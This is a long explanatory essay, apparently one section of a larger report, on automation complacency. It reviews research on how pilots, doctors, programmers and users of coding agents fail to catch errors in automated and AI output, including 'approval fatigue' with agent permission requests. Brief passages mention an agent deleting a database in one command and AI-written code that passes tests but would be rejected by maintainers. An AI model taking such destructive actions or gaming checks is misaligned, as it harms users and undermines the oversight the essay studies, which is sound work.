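Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Engineers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching machines and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

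Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but she pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

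The operator may also be unable to judge what the computer is doing. A computer can weigh more factors than a person and decide faster, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that same judgement is a poor test of the computer's decisions. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might pump faster as a leak grows, so the tank looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up.

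Taking over from a failed machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, a former expert may perform like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. They also need to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

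Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had learned the work by doing it manually, and that their successors would never have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human help, may need the most spending on training operators.

The paper's argument rests on earlier research and examples from industry, not on a new experiment. Some of it applies less to office work with AI, because a lawyer can usually spend an hour reviewing a chatbot's draft, while a pilot may have only seconds to react. But the lawyer can still lose the skill of drafting, and may have to judge work on a subject that the chatbot handles better than they do.

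### Watching four gauges

Accident records suggested early on that pilots were not monitoring their automation well. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were preoccupied with an indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the plane slowly descended until it crashed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites an analysis of incidents reported to NASA where overreliance on automation was suspected. In 77% of those incidents, the crew had probably failed to stay vigilant. We can't tell from such reports how often complacency occurs, because nobody files one when a pilot's inattention does no harm.

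Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Each participant steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected any that went wrong. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participant was supposed to report by pressing a key. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with the varying one.

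*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on this research, covers 24 participants. Of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, the automatic system caught 14 (87.5%) at its high setting and 9 (56.25%) at its low setting. Participants whose system varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the failures it missed, while those whose system stayed constant had a low detection rate throughout. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The participants who had used the constant system improved but still did worse than the others.

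Parasuraman's team suggested that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine performs consistently, but have to keep paying attention if its performance varies.

Among participants in this experiment who had a system of constant reliability, those with the 87.5% version detected about as large a share of its failures as those with the 56.25% version, which surprised the researchers. The experiment therefore did not find that people monitor a more reliable machine less carefully, though it is sometimes used as evidence for that. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The instructions may also have caused some of the inattention. The researchers told participants that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision, but also told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated.

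*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with the least reliable automation, they detected fewer failures than people who did the whole task by hand.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested systems with reliability closer to that of real aircraft equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft manually while watching several displays for failures. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired. It got worse as they gained experience with the system, and was worst for the displays that took the most thought to read. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. A single failure is closer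 to real work with very reliable equipment than a failure every few minutes, but it is little evidence of how well any one person monitors.

### Too little attention to go round

One explanation for these results is that people have limited attention and direct it to the tasks that need it most. In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants only monitor the gauges. Participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether the system's reliability was constant or varying. Complacency in this simulator therefore depended on having other work to do.

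Eye-tracking studies support this. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures. Putting the display in front of people is apparently not enough if they are thinking about another task.

People with a single task performed well, but each session lasted only 30 minutes and failures came every few minutes. The experiment therefore did not test a long watch over a machine that almost never fails, so its result does not contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

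Attention does seem to drift as people supervise automation for longer. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. On one day, it chose the wrong side 27 times in 67 encounters (40%), and on another only 5 times (7%). About every two minutes, participants reported what they had been thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. These thoughts were about equally common with both autopilots, even though participants trusted the more reliable one more and found it less demanding.

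On this evidence, boredom over time mattered more than reliability. But the study was small, and having to click a button to acknowledge every manoeuvre may have kept participants involved. An autopilot that is wrong 7% of the time is also far less reliable than the systems Bailey and Scerbo had in mind.

### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in images that imitated airport baggage scans. A later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Participants had no automation to trust and no second task, so trust and divided attention can't explain the rise.

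Part of the reason is that people learn to stop looking sooner when most searches find nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many of the misses to people who answered "no target" before their eyes had reached the target. People may also press the "no" key out of habit after pressing it so often. Hurrying is probably not the whole explanation, because people still missed rare targets when Wolfe's team later forced them to respond more slowly (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*).

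Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

Someone checking a good AI system's output is also looking for something that is usually absent. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, 99 out of 100 careful checks find nothing. The comparison with baggage screening is imperfect, because a checker can't always recognize a wrong figure in a report by sight and may have to look something up. Psychologists have measured the effect mainly in visual tasks, so its size in checking text or calculations is uncertain.

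### Trust, or a sensible use of time?

A third explanation is that people come to trust a machine that keeps working, and so check it less. The dissertation behind the 2007 experiments, Bailey's *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), found that participants trusted more reliable systems more, and that those who reported more trust were worse at monitoring. Some people may be inclined to trust machines from the start. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring an automated system and also at a task they did by hand.

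However, people sometimes underestimate machines. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which people thought an imperfect aid was less reliable than it was. In one, researchers told three groups that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, though its actual accuracy was 75% for every group. The groups told 60% and 75% both underestimated it, even though the second had heard the correct figure. In another study, people adjusted their trust as an aid's reliability changed, but these adjustments did not predict how well they identified its failures.

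The fourth explanation is that checking less is often reasonable. Someone who knows exactly how often a machine fails may still decide their time is better spent elsewhere because, as the cost formula showed, each check brings less benefit as errors become rarer. Merritt and colleagues point out that moving attention from a reliable automated task to a manual one can be rational. Some researchers therefore want to define complacency by comparing how often a person checks with how often they should, instead of inferring it from a missed failure. By that standard, a pilot who glances at a gauge every two minutes could be vigilant or complacent, depending on how often the gauge fails and what happens if nobody notices.

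People may miss a machine's failures because they trust it too much or because they sensibly spend their time on other tasks. An experiment that only counts missed failures can't distinguish these causes, which call for different responses. Telling people the machine's true error rate could correct misplaced trust, but it won't change the behaviour of someone who already knows the rate and has better uses for their time.

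The four explanations can apply at once. A nurse may trust a monitor because it has always worked, have six other patients to look after, and stop searching too soon on the rare occasion when something is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, describes complacency as the joint result of the person, the situation and the machine, with attention as the central factor.

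### When an aid is worse than nothing

A machine can also be so unreliable that people do better without it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled studies of automated aids that help people detect or diagnose problems. They estimated that when an aid was right less than about 70% of the time, people did worse on average with it than without it. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at 70% to 75%.

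An aid can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with an aid whose suggestions were right 82% of the time, one whose suggestions were right 50% of the time, or no aid. With only two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time provides no information, so the best strategy was to ignore it. Yet participants took longer to answer with it than with no aid. Even the 82% aid did not make them significantly faster.

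People may keep using an unreliable aid because it saves them effort when they are busy. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation when a fault made the plant too hard to run by hand.

The threshold is an average over particular tasks and doesn't apply to every use of AI. In most of these tasks, the person had to make the same judgement as the aid and couldn't quickly find out which was right. A programmer who can run a test on each suggestion is in a much better position. When checking is that easy and catches every error, even a system that is usually wrong can be worth using. Two aids with the same overall reliability can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit warnings about other aircraft, separates how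 well an alarm distinguishes danger from safety from how readily it goes off. An alarm that goes off too readily wastes the pilot's time, while one that doesn't go off readily enough misses real danger.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can improve by becoming more reliable or by taking over more of the job, which researchers call a higher degree of automation. In medicine, for example, a system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an automatic pump.

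In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed and people had to do the task themselves. More automation thus improved performance while it worked but worsened it after a failure, a pattern the researchers called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

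The pattern looked strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six studies that covered this change, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that people recover better from a failure if they have been making the decisions themselves. But only two of those six studies measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks. The whole analysis also used rankings based on whether differences were statistically significant, which ignored their size. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies.

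Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the finding would hold for professionals doing complicated work. They tested it with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that the predicted pattern did not appear. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they also questioned whether engineers should design complex workplaces based on such laboratory results.

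Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who did the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation (DOA) made no difference in the simulator but denied that this refuted their theory. The theory predicts a trade-off, so a fair test needs automation that clearly helps while it works and then fails. If extra automation doesn't help operators, they have little reason to depend on it. Wickens and colleagues have also conceded that few studies of real operators existed when they did the meta-analysis.

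The debate has since shifted to what should count as an automation failure. In a laboratory, a machine usually just stops or misses a signal, but in airline accidents it may work as designed in a situation its designers had not foreseen, while the crew misunderstand what it is doing. The nuclear study is a good reason not to apply figures from student experiments to experienced professionals. It is weaker evidence that professionals are immune, since professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners miss rare targets.

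### Rail signallers

Experienced staff may also judge automation by something other than its failure rate. Balfe and colleagues studied British rail signallers who used Automatic Route Setting, which sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first. The signallers could switch it off, but usually left it on and stepped in briefly when they expected it to make a poor choice. The system did not show which route it would set next, so they had to predict its decisions from experience.

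The researchers watched signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes each and recorded whether each person was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, such as reading a newspaper. Signallers also answered a questionnaire about nine aspects of trust. They behaved quite differently even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Their trust depended most on whether they understood what the system was doing and why, whereas laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on reliability and competence.

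The study suggests that people who can predict where a machine will go wrong can watch those places and leave the rest alone. The signallers had years to learn where a system with fixed rules would fail, and learning this is harder with AI software that changes every few months. The study doesn't show that reliability is unimportant. The system had been running successfully for decades, and if all the signallers considered it reliable, differences in reliability could hardly explain differences in their trust. The study also did not measure how many of the system's mistakes they missed.

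### Do more errors get through?

The number of errors that remain after checking depends on how many cases there are, how often the system is right, and how many of its errors people catch:

Residual errors = *N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)

*N* is the number of cases, *r* is the system's reliability (here, the share of cases it gets right) and *d* is the detection rate. The table uses invented values to show what can happen as a system improves and people check it less well.

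| Cases | Reliability | Errors made | Detection rate | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 30% | 700 |

When reliability rises from 90% to 95%, the system makes half as many errors, but the share that people miss rises from 20% to 50%, so residual errors increase by a quarter. At 99%, the system makes so few errors that residual errors fall to 70, even though checking is much worse. If the 99% reliable system then handles ten times as many cases, residual errors rise to 700.

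In general, a change reduces residual errors only if

*N*₂(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *d*₂) < *N*₁(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *d*₁)

where 1 stands for before the change and 2 for after. In words, the error rate has to fall by a larger factor than the growth in use multiplied by the growth in the share of errors missed. With the same 10,000 cases, the 95% system is an improvement only if people still catch more than 60% of its errors.

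Above a certain level of reliability, worse checking can't cancel out the gain. In the first row of the table, 2% of all cases end in an uncaught error. Once the system is wrong less than 2% of the time, fewer errors get through even if people stop checking, as long as the number of cases stays the same. The danger in this example is therefore greatest when reliability improves modestly, from 90% to somewhere below 98%.

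The experiments above don't show that residual errors usually rise. In Wolfe's study, targets became 50 times rarer while the share people missed grew about fourfold, which means 350 missed targets per 10,000 images when targets are common and 30 when they are rare. In the gauge experiment, people using the better of the two constant systems had 2 failures to catch every ten minutes instead of 7. They caught a similar share, so they missed fewer. Better automation can make people worse monitors and still make the whole system safer. Checking whether the system is safer requires measuring both *r* and *d* in the actual work.

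Greater use complicates the comparison, as it did with steamboats. The 700 uncaught errors in the last row come from 100,000 cases, a rate of 0.7%, compared with 2% at the start. Whether the extra use does harm depends on what would have happened to the 90,000 added cases without the system. If people would have handled them and made uncaught mistakes in 1%, the system reduces the errors in those cases from 900 to 630. If nobody would have handled them, the 630 errors are new, and the benefits of handling the cases have to outweigh them.

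The detection rate can also fall without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose 800 of the first system's 1,000 errors are obvious and people catch them all, while the other 200 are subtle and people miss them all. If developers then fix 500 of the obvious errors, people catch 300 of the remaining 500. The detection rate drops from 80% to 60%, although people are as good at checking as before and the same 200 errors get through. A firm that saw this drop might wrongly blame staff complacency, when the rate fell because a larger share of the remaining errors were subtle.

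Most firms would not see the drop, because they know only about the errors that someone catches. In the table, caught errors fall from 800 to 250 as reliability rises from 90% to 95%. A manager reading those records would probably conclude that the system had become more than three times as safe, even though more errors were reaching customers.

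## How well do people check the output of current AI?

In recent trials, doctors who received wrong advice from an AI system reached the right answer only about a third to three-fifths of the time. People answering general reasoning questions were easier to mislead. But in trials that also tested people without AI, people usually did better with it, because the advice was right more often than wrong. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

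### Experiments before chatbots

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they saw. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, accepted its choices more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. The 1993 gauge experiment found no such difference between better and worse automation, so Dell'Acqua's result is more direct evidence that people check a better system less.

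Radiologists can also follow bad advice on images they are able to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

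In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%, so people must sometimes have overruled the AI when it was right.

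Pairs of people and AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. In a bird identification experiment, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Someone who knows birds well can probably tell when the AI is wrong. Pairs also seemed to do better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a human reviewer will make results less accurate than the AI's alone on a growing share of tasks.

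### Doctors with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

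Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the second group was right in about 62% of those cases, or about 54% after the researchers' statistical adjustments. The course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so its results can't be used to tell whether flawed advice was worse than none.

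A dermatology trial did measure both, using the AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches medical guidelines and textbooks and cites passages to support its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and could change their answers. The table uses the study's published counts to separate decisions where CORA was right from those where it was wrong.

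| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right on their own | Physicians right after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

CORA helped the physicians overall, and only one of the 46 did worse with it. But CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. When CORA was wrong, they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers they had started with. In the other 44 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician had also started with a wrong answer and never found the right one, which suggests that people are unlikely to catch an AI's mistake when they don't know the answer themselves.

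Bad advice was more convincing when citations seemed to support it. When physicians thought that at least one cited passage supported a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. Developers add citations partly so that users can check a claim, but a passage about the right disease can seem to support a claim when it doesn't. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so some of the difference may arise because harder questions came with more convincing passages.

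Doctors can also ignore good advice from AI. In a randomised study reported in *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 US physicians write plans for the kind of cases that general doctors refer to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out useful recommendations from GPT-5.4, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. Adding all of the model's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the model achieved.

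Wu and colleagues also tested the AI systems without doctors and found that omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor can check and agree with every item in an AI's plan and still miss an omission. To notice it, the doctor has to think about what the plan should contain, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, summarises three other randomised trials. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In one later trial, AI improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but they took longer. In the other, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the later trials.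 Adding a doctor to a good model therefore does not automatically make its answers more accurate, at least on written cases. These trials leave out much of what a doctor contributes in a clinic, such as examining the patient and noticing that the written history is wrong.

### People answering reasoning questions

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

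Participants who could consult a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. That figure presumably covers only the questions on which they consulted it, since they answered many without it. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

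Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but accepting the answers was not necessarily a bad strategy. If the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 held for a chatbot of any quality, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Most current chatbots easily meet that standard on questions like these. The habit of accepting a good chatbot's answers therefore makes people more accurate on average, but it also means they miss its occasional errors.

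People can learn to distrust a bad assistant if somebody tells them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed science, logic and probability questions with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time.

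The participants had little chance of spotting the errors unaided. The researchers had chosen difficult questions with two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Office workers are in a similar position when they ask a chatbot about a subject they don't know. They also rarely get feedback as fast or as clear as the participants did. An employee may not learn that a contract clause was wrong until months later, if at all.

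In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants received feedback on each question and extra money for correct answers, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The feedback may not have prevented this because the errors were hard to predict. People can learn to ignore an assistant that is always wrong, but finding out about an occasional mistake doesn't show them where the next one will be.

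### Programmers

Programmers have good tools for checking AI's work, but fewer controlled experiments have measured how many of its errors they catch. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current tools. The misplaced confidence may have persisted, since Shaw and Nave saw it again in 2026.

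AI can also distract reviewers from problems it has not mentioned. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs, sometimes starting from a review written by a language model. Experts who were given an AI review tended to focus on the code it flagged instead of searching the rest. They found more minor problems than experts working alone, but no greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. The study did not test how well people review code written by AI, but someone who asks one AI model to check another's work could be misled in the same way.

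Experienced developers also take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed the tests. The second assumption is often wrong. When METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, though some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written. The result also suggests that human review can work, because the maintainers, who knew their projects well and read carefully, found problems that the tests had missed.

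### When thinking costs more than it gains

People may accept advice they could improve on because improving it is not worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a model in which a person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. The person receives a reward γ for a correct answer and pays a penalty β for a wrong one. Solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*_AI and the person with probability *P*_H, the person does best by accepting the AI's answer when

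*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a worker would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to $10, the worker's extra 10 points of accuracy are worth $1. A worker who would pay $2 to avoid the effort of thinking should then accept the AI's answer, as long as the AI is right at least 70% of the time. If the reward and penalty add up to $50, the extra accuracy is worth $5, so the worker should do the thinking.

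Holstein and colleagues call the first case overreliance, because the worker would have been more accurate alone. But the effort saved also matters, and as in the model by Huang and colleagues, the problem arises when the worker has less at stake than other people. If a wrong answer costs a customer $50 and the worker $10, the worker saves $2 worth of effort by exposing the customer to an average loss of $5.

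The proposed remedy is a bonus for solving a problem correctly without accepting the AI's answer. A bonus of λ/*P*_H exactly offsets the effort of solving the problem, so the worker accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as likely as the worker to be right. In the example, this bonus is about $2.22.

To test the idea, the researchers paid 180 people to identify objects in distorted pictures. Each person saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and had five minutes for up to 30 pictures. One group received a standard payment for each correct answer. Another received a smaller payment plus a fixed bonus for solving any picture alone. The last group could earn a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

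| Payment per correct answer | Share of AI answers accepted without trying | Accuracy | Pictures completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving alone when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly changed people's choices but changed their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Some people in the fixed-bonus group earned more by choosing to solve the picture themselves and then copying the AI's answer. Answers that matched the AI's in this way were more common in that group (45%) than with the standard payment (17%), though some of these people would have reached the same answer on their own.

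The targeted bonus worked better on the pictures where it mattered most, those that people usually identify more accurately than the AI. It raised accuracy on these pictures from 49.9% to 57.3%. But people offered this bonus also found the work more demanding and completed fewer pictures, so they finished with roughly one fewer correct answer than people on the standard payment.

The standard group was also less careless than one might expect from the model. Its members accepted the AI's answer on 73% of the pictures where the AI was usually better than people, but on only 22% of those where people were usually better. With a useful confidence score, they could already tell fairly well when to rely on their own judgment. Participants in the trials with doctors and reasoning questions had no such score.

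### Checking at work

Surveys suggest that many workers skip checks, though most of the surveys don't measure how often. As noted earlier, 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. That figure comes from a 2025 University of Melbourne survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, partly funded by KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. In the same survey, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

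In a survey that Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it profits if firms worry about unchecked code. The 52% who didn't always check include people who check nearly everything, and some AI-written code hardly needs checking, such as a script that someone will run once and delete.

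Workers who do check carefully may find it hard to keep up. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang) reports on a panel discussion with people from industry in New Zealand. According to the panel, the writer of a report used to do about 80% of the work and an expert reviewer did the rest. Now an employee can generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour, and the reviewer does more than 80% of the work. Some reviewers let problems go because they can't handle the volume. These are the impressions of a few panellists, but they suggest that errors can get through even when reviewers know not to trust a report unchecked, because they don't have time to check everything.

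Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which those whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. Hallsworth points out that reviewers can have too much to check or too little to keep them alert, and that the same person can experience both in one day.

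### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they edit files or run commands, and a user may have to answer dozens of these requests in an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this wears users down. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is safe, often with little sign of why the agent chose it. The agent also produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them. After enough harmless requests, users stop paying attention to what they approve, which the researchers call "approval fatigue".

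According to the paper, careless approvals could also make the agents themselves worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they treat an approval as a sign that an action was good, an agent could learn to repeat actions that nobody had really examined. Mitchell and colleagues also expect supervisors to lose skill, as Bainbridge did. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and they describe some of the evidence on agents as early.

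Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, fit part of this argument. The company reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. That could be a sign of fatigue, but careful users would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

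Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The British rail signallers did something similar when they left the automatic system on and intervened when they expected a bad decision. Supervising this way may also be a better use of attention than reading 50 requests to open a file.

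The figures don't show whether the experienced users caught more errors. They may have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks, or because they no longer received permission requests and had to interrupt to stop actions they would once have refused. Some errors also happen too quickly to interrupt. If an agent deletes a database in one command, a user who is watching learns of it only afterwards, whereas a permission request would have let them prevent it. Letting an agent act without asking is therefore safer when its actions are easy to undo.

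### Does better AI get less checking?

Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the growing freedom that users give Claude Code both suggest that people check AI less as it proves reliable. But in experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants relied heavily on the language model from the first conversations, and their reliance fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. They followed language models' advice 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Complacency with older automation seemed to build up over a long run of success, but people may now trust a chatbot they have never used, perhaps because they have used others.

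Few trials have tested people with an AI that is nearly always right. The share of wrong answers was 12.5% in the dermatology trial, 30% in the later part of the radiology experiment and 50% for the misled group in Pakistan. If only 1% of answers were wrong, people might miss an even larger share of the errors, as they do with rare targets in baggage scans, and the remaining errors would probably be more subtle. But doctors who use one system for years might learn its weaknesses, which nobody can do in a session of 16 questions. Trials have also mostly used short, self-contained questions, so they provide little evidence of how well a manager can check several hours of an agent's work.

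Testing how well people check a very reliable system would take a much larger trial. If CORA had been wrong 1% of the time, the 46 physicians would have seen about 7 wrong answers between them instead of 92. Each physician would have had to answer 200 questions for the group to see 92.

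## What does automated driving show about adoption and risk?

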